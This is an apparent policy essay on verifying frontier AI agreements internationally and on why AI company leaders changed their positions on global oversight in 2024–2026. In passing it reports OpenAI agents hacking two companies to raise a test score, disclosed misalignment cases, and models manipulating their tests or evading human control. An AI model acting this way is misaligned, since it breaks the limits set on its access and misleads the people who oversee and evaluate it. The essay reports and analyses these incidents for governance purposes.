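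The Chinese government could learn about the American training run from public announcements and its own spies, but only the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would clearly give an international inspector the right to examine it. Hassabis's testers and Amodei's evaluators would report to American institutions or to the public, so Chinese officials would have to take their word for it, which American officials refuse to do with China.

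### Why AI is harder to check than uranium

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly, as the ability to attest to what another party has done. For AI, that could include how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran and the results, how people use the model afterwards, and how much computing power all of this took. The verifier has to find this out without exposing the developer's secrets or making its systems less secure. The IAEA protects commercial secrets too, but it can do much of its work by weighing and measuring nuclear material.

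Training is easy to hide because it happens in ordinary data centres. An enrichment plant does one main job, but a data centre with 30,000 AI chips can use them to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Satellite images or power bills can show an inspector that a building could be used for training, but that is also true of many other buildings. A developer could also split the work between sites or rent chips abroad.

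Deleting an AI model is harder to verify than dismantling a nuclear weapon. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked years of production records to see whether all the uranium was accounted for. A company that admitted to having a forbidden model and promised to delete it could not offer equivalent proof, because keeping a copy of the weights uses up no material that inspectors could find missing.

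The third difficulty is that thresholds go out of date. The significance of eight kilograms of plutonium barely changes from year to year, but researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, a plausible assumption, the model that took 30,000 chips 96 days to train could be trained in the same time with about 3,300 chips two years later and about 120 after five. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each cut would give it more places to watch.

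The stock of chips is changing quickly too. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, about three-quarters of it is always less than a year old. This helps inspectors because new chips come from a small number of factories, most importantly TSMC's in Taiwan, while old ones may be anywhere. A system that began counting chips at the factory would soon cover most of the world's capacity.

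Anthropic acknowledged much of this in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 post on self-improving AI. Gordon Goldstein, in his article for the Council, drew four obstacles to arms control from it:

1. Earlier verification systems, such as the one for the 1987 missile treaty, took decades to build. "We don't have that long", Anthropic wrote.
2. AI is harder to control than missiles. Developers can conceal training more easily than governments can conceal silos, the inputs have many uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.
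3. The system would have to cover every serious developer in the world, so that none could use the slowdown to overtake the rest in secret.
4. Once AI does the research itself, the pace of progress would depend entirely on computing power, so the companies that design and make chips would have to be part of any arrangement.

The fourth point could help inspectors. If progress depends on chips and no longer on clever people, chips are the only thing to limit. But hidden chips would also become much more valuable.

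Goldstein added China as a fifth obstacle. He noted that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's analysis of how to manage self-improving AI, and thought Beijing was interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. The omission is odd, since Anthropic had published a whole paper about competition with China three weeks earlier. But China is better understood as the reason several of the other obstacles are so hard than as a separate one. Britain and the United States would also struggle to check each other's data centres, but they would worry far less about what they had missed.

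Others are less sure that Beijing will stay opposed. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's September call for pacing as "fearmongering", but they thought this probably reflected the state of relations with Washington more than a permanent position. Singer thought China's stance might change if its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, though American companies saw such signs for some time before their leaders called for a slowdown.

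### Methods of checking

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed the request by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. They described the science of verification as "nascent" and thought it was not yet clear what was technically possible.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, several American universities and arms-control institutes, judged that governments could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, while some others would first require major investment. How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it forbids. A limit on very large training runs is easier to check than a ban on a line of research, because a small team could pursue the research on a few machines.

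On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by twelve researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation between the two countries and looked at how to turn broad safety goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discussed three approaches, which the researchers thought worked best together. Oversight-based checking relies mainly on people, such as Amodei's evaluators. Proof-based checking relies on technical evidence that a developer can hand over, and infrastructure-based checking relies on the chips and data centres.

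Proof is the least familiar of these, but the basic idea is simple. One version works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the snapshot.
2. After training, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
3. The developer repeats the training for those intervals on a machine that both sides trust, and the inspector compares the results with the fingerprints.

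If the developer lied about a fraction *f* of the intervals and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching the lie is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector never has to take the model away, which reduces the risk of theft. But the method only tests what a developer has declared. It would not find a second run in another building, and governments have usually cheated on nuclear agreements at undeclared sites.

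Finding the second run requires knowing where the chips are. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead through an executive council. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in the example above, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Coalition governments would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence, power use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory.

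Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. That limit is low, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, though, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone who stayed below the limit would need years to break the ban. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, until engineers could build tamper-resistant checks into the hardware.

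The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is much closer to an IAEA than anything the company leaders proposed in 2026, and stricter in several ways. It covers the two strongest powers as fully as any other country. It also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and they list its drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments. Several near-frontier models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, already exceeded the agreement's computing limit, so a company that depends on selling better models each year could not easily endorse it.

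### Can a US-led body speak for the world or see into China?

Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute about Amodei's coalition of democracies, argued that any serious system needs a way to see where the risks are and some consent from the people expected to obey it. His points apply almost equally to a US-led forum or standards body. He noted that poorer countries appear once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might share. Yet many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a new pandemic, so they have a lot at stake in rules they would not help write. Ryan wants them to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

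An American president proposed the IAEA, and eight countries friendly to Washington wrote the first drafts of its statute. In 1956 the group widened to include the Soviet Union, India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia, which won changes. The agency operated for 27 years before China joined in 1984. An American start therefore doesn't rule out an international agency. Whether rivals can still change the rules when they join seems to matter more. That is a reason to invite China and India while the forum is still being designed, rather than follow the order Hassabis suggested, in which other countries adopt standards that an American body has already settled.

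An American body could examine some Chinese models, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. American testers can download these models and study them for as long as they like, which Chinese testers can't do with Claude or the best versions of GPT. But the downloads don't show what a company is training now or keeping to itself.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested a more modest alternative to a joint body, in which the two countries would exchange information on emerging threats and on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Governments could do some of this officially, and academics and former officials could handle the less sensitive parts. Each side benefits if the other is careful, even if neither can check that it is. But sharing test methods would not stop either government from building a dangerous model.

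### Do voluntary standards change anything?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

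The federal testing scheme is voluntary too. An executive order in early June told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The administration had earlier considered 90 days, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech that is wary of letting security agencies review software before publication.

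In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asked why the industry should regulate that race. Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and was ahead of OpenAI at the time. A company in that position gains from a slowdown that keeps competitors in their current order, whether or not its fears are sincere.

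Lehane replies that voluntary standards would complement compulsory ones. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, and said it would help build a voluntary scheme in the meantime. OpenAI also wanted companies to notify any organisation that one of their models had broken into. Starting with voluntary standards is reasonable, provided that mandatory rules follow.

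A voluntary scheme that covers five of six leading companies would remove less than five-sixths of the danger. Leicht argued that if even one major developer stays out, "we still face almost as much risk", and Zuckerberg had already said he saw no need for industry-wide coordination. The careful companies would also lose customers to the one that stayed out, so the scheme would tend to weaken over time. Voluntary rules work better for tasks that don't put anyone at a disadvantage, such as agreeing on how to test for a dangerous skill. They work worst for a slowdown, which is what the leaders now most want from an international body.

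### How much surveillance would a slowdown take?

The Internet Governance Project thinks a global pause is unworkable. In its view, every government and every computer company would have to take part, and countries such as the United States, China, Russia and India would not trust one another enough to stop or to open their best technology to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors found a violation, nobody could force a powerful government to comply. If the pause did work, it would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide.

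The plan from Scher and colleagues shows that this concern is reasonable. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, including many universities and medium-sized companies, would have to keep them where inspectors could watch. Governments would also police what some scientists may study. A dictatorship would have few qualms about using such powers for other purposes.

Amodei answers that pacing would let companies keep training. He wants them to take enough time over safeguards, and evaluators to confirm that they have done so. The surveillance would mostly apply to a few companies that had agreed to it.

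Both sides can be right, because the amount of surveillance needed depends on how long the restraint is meant to last. Under the assumption used earlier, a training run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 10,000 after a year and 3,300 after two, so a slowdown of a year or two would involve watching only large data centres. After about seven years, the same run would fit on 16 chips. The ban that Scher and colleagues want could last for decades, so it has to cover almost everywhere from the start. A government that supports a short slowdown should therefore be clear about what will end it, or it may end up running a long one.

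### A pact between countries that don't trust each other

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments could reach an agreement without settling their differences on censorship, privacy or military AI, as long as they agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Wagman, who once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, would negotiate warning signs rather than a speed limit for AI. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of development before a model became dangerous.

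Her pact would accept imperfect verification and try to make cheating detectable and costly enough that complying was the sensible choice. The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats successfully, loses *C* if somebody catches it, and expects to be caught with probability *p*. It does better by complying when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If inspectors catch four cheats in five, the penalty only has to exceed a quarter of the gain to deter cheating, but if they catch one in five, it has to exceed four times the gain. That may be feasible for ordinary agreements. With AI, a government might believe the gain was lasting military superiority, and few penalties are four times as large as that. So the pact would rely mostly on catching cheats early, before they had gained much. Export controls could supply part of the penalty, as Salib suggested when he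 proposed threatening to throttle China's AI, but China has fewer ways of throttling America's.

Choosing warning signs is difficult because most of Wagman's examples can be seen only from inside a company. They include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sudden gains in biological or cyber skills, and unusual growth in the use of computing power. Outsiders might be able to detect the last of these. Wagman's plan includes embedded evaluators, but she notes that they settle matters inside a laboratory and not between rival countries. Her pact would work better if each country accepted evaluators that the other trusted, which would be a limited form of the inspection rights that the 2026 proposals leave out.

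Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that good verification tools would let both countries slow down without naive trust, as such tools did in nuclear arms control. The Internet Governance Project is doubtful because of its experience trying to promote a neutral international organisation to determine who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew well enough what to build but could not get rival states to commit to it.

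Governments have moved a little toward commitment. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May produced a plan for official talks on AI, although Beijing announced it without a matching American statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agreement on an incident hotline followed in September. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work on those measures together.

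Arms control offers a precedent for testing monitoring tools before anyone signs a treaty. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments were still arguing about whether such monitoring could work. Two years later each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties limiting the size of tests. An equivalent for AI might be one data centre in each country where the other's engineers could try to determine, with the owner's permission, whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

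## What drove the changes of position?

From the middle of 2024, OpenAI gradually stopped asking for an international agency, while Microsoft dropped its request for licences and Anthropic put most of its effort into chip controls. Then in 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each asked for standards that would apply across borders, a coordinated slowdown, or both.

Executives rarely say why they dropped an idea, and they have reason to choose a flattering explanation when they take it up again, so any account of their motives is mostly inference. Dates help, because a cause has to come before its effect. Comparing companies also helps, because pressure that affects Meta and Anthropic equally can't explain why they disagree. With only five companies, these tests can weaken an explanation but not prove one.

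| Date | What happened | What company leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal President Biden's AI order | Altman makes the IAEA one model among several |
| October 2024 | – | Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the election | – |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Smith asks for help with exports; Amodei argues for chip controls |
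| February 2025 | Vance attacks excessive regulation in Paris | Hassabis still wants worldwide rules but doubts that countries will agree |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing on competition with China | Altman and Smith ask for light rules |
| February 2026 | The US rejects global governance of AI in New Delhi | Altman suggests "something like the IAEA" |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos Preview | – |
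| Early June 2026 | Executive order on voluntary testing | Anthropic wants the option of a slowdown; Altman wants an international organisation; Amodei wants an FAA for AI |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department order on Anthropic's models | – |
| 1–14 July 2026 | – | Altman proposes a forum, and Hassabis a US standards body |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | – |
| 28 July 2026 | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Altman says OpenAI researchers helped shape it |
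| 12 September 2026 | – | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman agrees |
| 22–23 September 2026 | Trump rejects global regulation at the UN | Altman and Amodei ask the Security Council for global cooperation |

### The turn away

Trump's return to office could better explain the changes of position in 2025 than those in 2024. Altman's July 2024 op-ed, which proposed a democratic coalition and several models for governing AI, came out more than three months before the election. He may have been preparing for a Republican victory, since ten days earlier the party had adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. But nobody has documented that this was his motive, and a promise to beat China would have pleased either party.

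In 2023 senators asked Altman what kind of agency he would design, but by May 2025 the politics had clearly changed. Axios (2025) concluded from that month's Senate hearing, where Altman and Brad Smith testified, that "safety, civil rights and moving slowly are out". Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, told the witnesses that "standards is a code word for regulation", which would have discouraged anyone who had come to propose an international standards body. When another senator asked Altman whether the industry could regulate itself, he replied that some policy was good but "it's easy for it to go too far".

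Politics can't be the whole explanation, because the companies didn't move together. Hassabis kept naming CERN and the IAEA in interviews. Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves (Fortune, 2026). He had also stayed away from White House events that other technology leaders attended, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. But he too felt some pressure. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that when the White House attacked Anthropic in October 2025, Amodei rebutted the criticism and aligned himself with Vice President Vance.

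Politics had made it riskier to ask for regulation, and each company had to decide whether to do so anyway. OpenAI had a particular reason not to. The day after Trump's inauguration, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, which would need land, power and chips. He toured the Stargate site in Texas the day before he testified in May. A company asking that much of Washington would naturally limit its other requests, though it would be too strong to say that Altman gave up the agency in exchange for data centres.

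Opponents of regulation cited rivalry with China more often than any other reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a single day. The change of position had already begun by then, since Altman and Amodei had both called in 2024 for democracies to stay ahead in AI, so DeepSeek mainly gave them a better example.

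Rivalry can also be a reason to create an agency. Altman cited the IAEA in both 2023 and 2026 because rivals had built it together. By the summer of 2026, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If Chinese competition had driven the leaders away from global bodies in 2025, closer competition should have kept them away a year later.

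Commercial pressure has the same weakness as an explanation. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Commercial pressure should have made a company with that much to lose talk less about slowing down, but Anthropic talked more. It better explains why OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted many rules for the products they were already selling, whatever their leaders said about future ones, but that resistance hardly changed.

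Hassabis was the only leader who said publicly that he was losing confidence in governments' ability to cooperate, though he was also the one who kept asking them to. Altman may have had the same doubts privately, but they can't explain both of his changes of position, because cooperation had not improved by February 2026, when Altman mentioned the IAEA again. Such doubts are a much better explanation for Hassabis's 2026 plan to begin with an American body.

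The danger may also have come to seem less urgent. OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority ten weeks after releasing GPT-4, which had startled people. By November 2025 the company was treating the AI of the time as something society could absorb with ordinary policy. Amodei has since written that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to study "the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Changes in how urgent the danger seemed would explain why OpenAI lost interest and why interest returned when models became dangerous. They don't explain Amodei's position in early 2025, when he expected AI to match a country's worth of geniuses within two years and still asked for a lead over China.

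The most likely explanation for OpenAI's change of position is that its leaders became less alarmed about AI from mid-2024, and that the politics of early 2025 then made it politically risky to ask for regulation. The order of events supports this, but Altman has never confirmed it.

### New evidence of danger

The leaders say that new evidence changed their minds, and much of the timing fits. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two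 weeks, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August.

Anthropic and Google also disclosed safety incidents, and by the end of September OpenAI had disclosed nine cases of misalignment, in which models pursued aims their developers did not intend, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026).

People outside the AI companies also changed position. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that news of Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to back a federal AI safety bill. A Republican colleague had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Her change of mind is better evidence than any chief executive's, because she had no model to promote.

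Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined that claim in the summer and found good evidence for part of it. The length of software task that models can complete had been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. IFP could not establish whether this was already making AI as a whole improve faster. Anthropic's own tests showed a steeper trend beginning with Mythos, while the independent group Epoch AI saw no speed-up in its benchmarks as of August. An acceleration inside a company would appear in benchmarks of released models some months late, so Amodei could see it first. He could also exaggerate it, though the figures came from several sources.

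Two facts fit this explanation badly. Altman revived the IAEA idea almost seven weeks before Anthropic revealed Mythos. He may have seen similar abilities in OpenAI's unreleased models, but he didn't mention any. One of Meta's models hacked another company that summer, yet Zuckerberg still opposed industry-wide coordination. Meta was behind the leading companies, and a coordinated slowdown might have kept it there.

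### Pressure from staff

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, and more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it within a day or so (Nolan, 2026). Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming burst of progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Such employees have some influence over policy because they are hard to replace. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and that its competitors have offered top engineers packages worth eight or nine figures.

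The letter is unlikely to have caused the return, though, because Anthropic, Altman and Hassabis had all published their main proposals by the middle of July. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he was already talking to the White House about tools for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He welcomed the letter, so it would have put little pressure on him. Meta's employees also signed, but their boss ignored them.

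The letter may have mattered more in September, when Amodei took the title of his essay from it and linked to it. State politicians also pressed the companies. In a letter of 4 September posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked all frontier laboratories to agree at once on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Amodei's essay, published eight days later, included both pacing and third-party verification, but Anthropic had been arguing for a verified slowdown since June.

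### Washington intervenes

In June the US government showed that it could stop a model overnight. On 12 June a Commerce Department order barred foreigners, including those in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not easily separate foreigners from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6.

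Investors were alarmed. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that it was "hugely bearish", and other investors said they could accept regulation but not case-by-case decisions. The Institute for Law & AI objected that officials were using legal powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. Foreign governments were also worried, and Britain began to study how losing access to American models would affect it. A company in this position has reason to want a standard procedure, and its foreign customers have reason to want that procedure to be international.

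The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* argued that the timing of the July proposals was "not random", and Hassabis's plan supports that. He called the freeze on Anthropic's models a wake-up call, and he asked companies to share models up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in the June executive order.

The Commerce Department's intervention cannot have started the return, however, because Favaro and Clark's post, Altman and Pachocki's plan and Amodei's essay all came out between 4 and 10 June, before the department acted. The intervention was awkward for Anthropic because it came within two days of Amodei asking for a government able to block dangerous models. The company replied that officials were worried about a narrow flaw that other models shared. Anthropic could object and still want a regulator, since Amodei had asked for one that tests models first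 and protects companies from political favouritism.

### Not deference

Company leaders were not simply telling Washington what it wanted to hear, since they kept raising the subject in September despite Trump's opposition. After Amodei's essay, Trump wrote on his social network that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that AI's only necessary safeguard was a "high IQ" president. He singled out Amodei by name and boasted of the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for global cooperation the next day.

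The two men did not face equal risk in disagreeing with the president. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to drop limits on how its models could be used. Altman was expected at that week's state dinner for Xi Jinping, so he could apparently disagree with the president and still be welcome at the White House.

Deference to US officials may still explain why the proposals called for an American-led body. Axios reported in July that officials were privately admitting a hands-off approach was untenable. An American-led body was the form of international oversight they were most likely to accept. This explanation is an inference, though, and Altman had also wanted American leadership in 2023, under a different president.

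### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

The staff who signed the July letter wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rival companies would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. Its probability is 10% if both race, 9% if one slows down and 5% if both do. A company that slows down alone reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 1 but loses 3 by falling behind, so it keeps racing. If both slow down, each reduces that expected loss by 5 and loses perhaps 1 in delayed sales, so both would sign an agreement to slow down if they trusted it. If every probability were ten times smaller, the agreement would reduce each company's expected loss by only 0.5 and each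 would still lose 1 in delayed sales, so neither would want it.

The leaders' fear of slowing down alone therefore explains why they ask for agreements instead of stopping. But that fear was as strong in 2024 as in 2026, so something else must have changed, and the best candidate is a greater sense of danger. The model may also explain why proposing an agency was easy in 2023, when it would have required almost no sacrifice from the companies.

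In practice, companies do slow down alone for short periods. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman told the Security Council that "we have unilaterally slowed down in the past". A two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the year or two that Amodei wanted, and a company that has had an accident itself finds it harder to ignore the danger of its own models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

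David Sacks has argued most persistently that none of this is sincere. In October 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark about the need for appropriate fear, while the White House was fighting over whether to ban state AI laws, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). In an interview the following March, quoted by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026), he complained that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, which would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". He conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but argued that the effect would be the same.

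A rule can protect large companies even if its author means well. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through certification. Two Fudan University researchers, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, add that Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing, so making the tests compulsory would cost it little and its smaller rivals a lot. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned officials about open-weight models, which compete with the closed models they sell (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

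Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Clark had made the same argument, comparing transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder. He thought the alternative was a panicked, restrictive reaction like those that followed nuclear accidents. Kahn observed that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them must follow food safety rules. The comparison is a little too easy, because a frontier AI company needs billions of dollars and a restaurant doesn't. But that expense limits the number of frontier companies far more than any proposed test would.

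Several companies' positions also don't fit the charge that leaders ask for rules to protect a lead. If the charge were right, Google would have wanted a strict regulator in 2023, but it opposed one. OpenAI would have kept asking for licences in 2025, when it was still ahead, but it stopped. Anthropic asked for compulsory tests in 2023, when it was a small company with a fraction of OpenAI's sales. Meta's resistance does fit, since a company that is catching up has most to fear from new barriers.

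Critics also suspect that the leaders prefer rules that will never be adopted. An international agency needs the consent of Washington and Beijing, so a chief executive can call for one without much risk. *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (Axios, 2026) warned in April that even in Washington the executives' plans might be "pipe dreams", because Congress has so often failed to pass technology laws. The suspicion is stronger against Altman than against Amodei, whose company asked in June for a federal law with fines tied to a company's global revenue and rising with each violation (Quartz, 2026), when a vaguer proposal could have been enough to look responsible.

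Commercial interests may also have played a part. Anthropic suggested a slowdown days after it filed to sell shares to the public, and critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Yao and Guo think a reputation for safety is an asset that investors can price. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" because it hasn't delayed the share sale. However, the president responded to Amodei's September warning with a public attack and a hint of penalties, which a company would be unlikely to plan as marketing. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of judging corporate claims and concluded that Clark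 and Amodei "aren't faking".

Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, and investors in start-ups generally prefer fewer rules. Sacks's financial interests, like Amodei's shares in Anthropic, are a reason to check each man's argument rather than dismiss it.

### "So you can form a cartel"

The day after Amodei's September essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier developers and could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to. He accused them of wanting competition law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and objected to any official approval system that replaced product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

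The cartel complaint has some merit. When rivals agree to hold back products, customers usually lose, and the two companies were in a price war that a shared limit might have eased. But his advice was contradictory, because competition law might forbid competitors from agreeing not to build something. Leicht and Singer noted that the president could use that law to stop the industry from coordinating. Product liability is a serious alternative for ordinary harms. From 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless. But liability still comes too late for the largest harms, which are the ones that worried Amodei.

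Sacks and Karpf, who agree about little else, both distrust the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan. Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the group that Amodei suggested. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. He expects evaluators who earn much less than the engineers they work beside to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and evaluators paid well by Anthropic's backers to be lenient with it. He cites Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. Bank supervisors avoid the problem because the government sends them and can punish the bank. Amodei's later demand for legislation would partly address this objection.

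The releases that followed the September call gave the critics new examples to cite. On 22 September, ten days after the call, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. Both companies cut prices, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched its flagship at a lower price.

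The companies' defence is partly reasonable, because the releases were cheaper versions of existing abilities and did not go beyond them. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. Amodei had also written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". But he and Altman had promised so little that no release could have broken their promises, since neither had named a rate of progress that a new model could exceed.

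A company's position on a law that would bind it is a better test of its motives than its speeches or releases. In July OpenAI and Anthropic backed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. The version Anthropic backed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions on 21 July, the day it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Critics who think OpenAI prefers its regulation distant can cite that decision. Anthropic is unlikely to have backed the stricter bill only to burden its rivals, as the same critics could argue, because the attorney general could sue Anthropic too.
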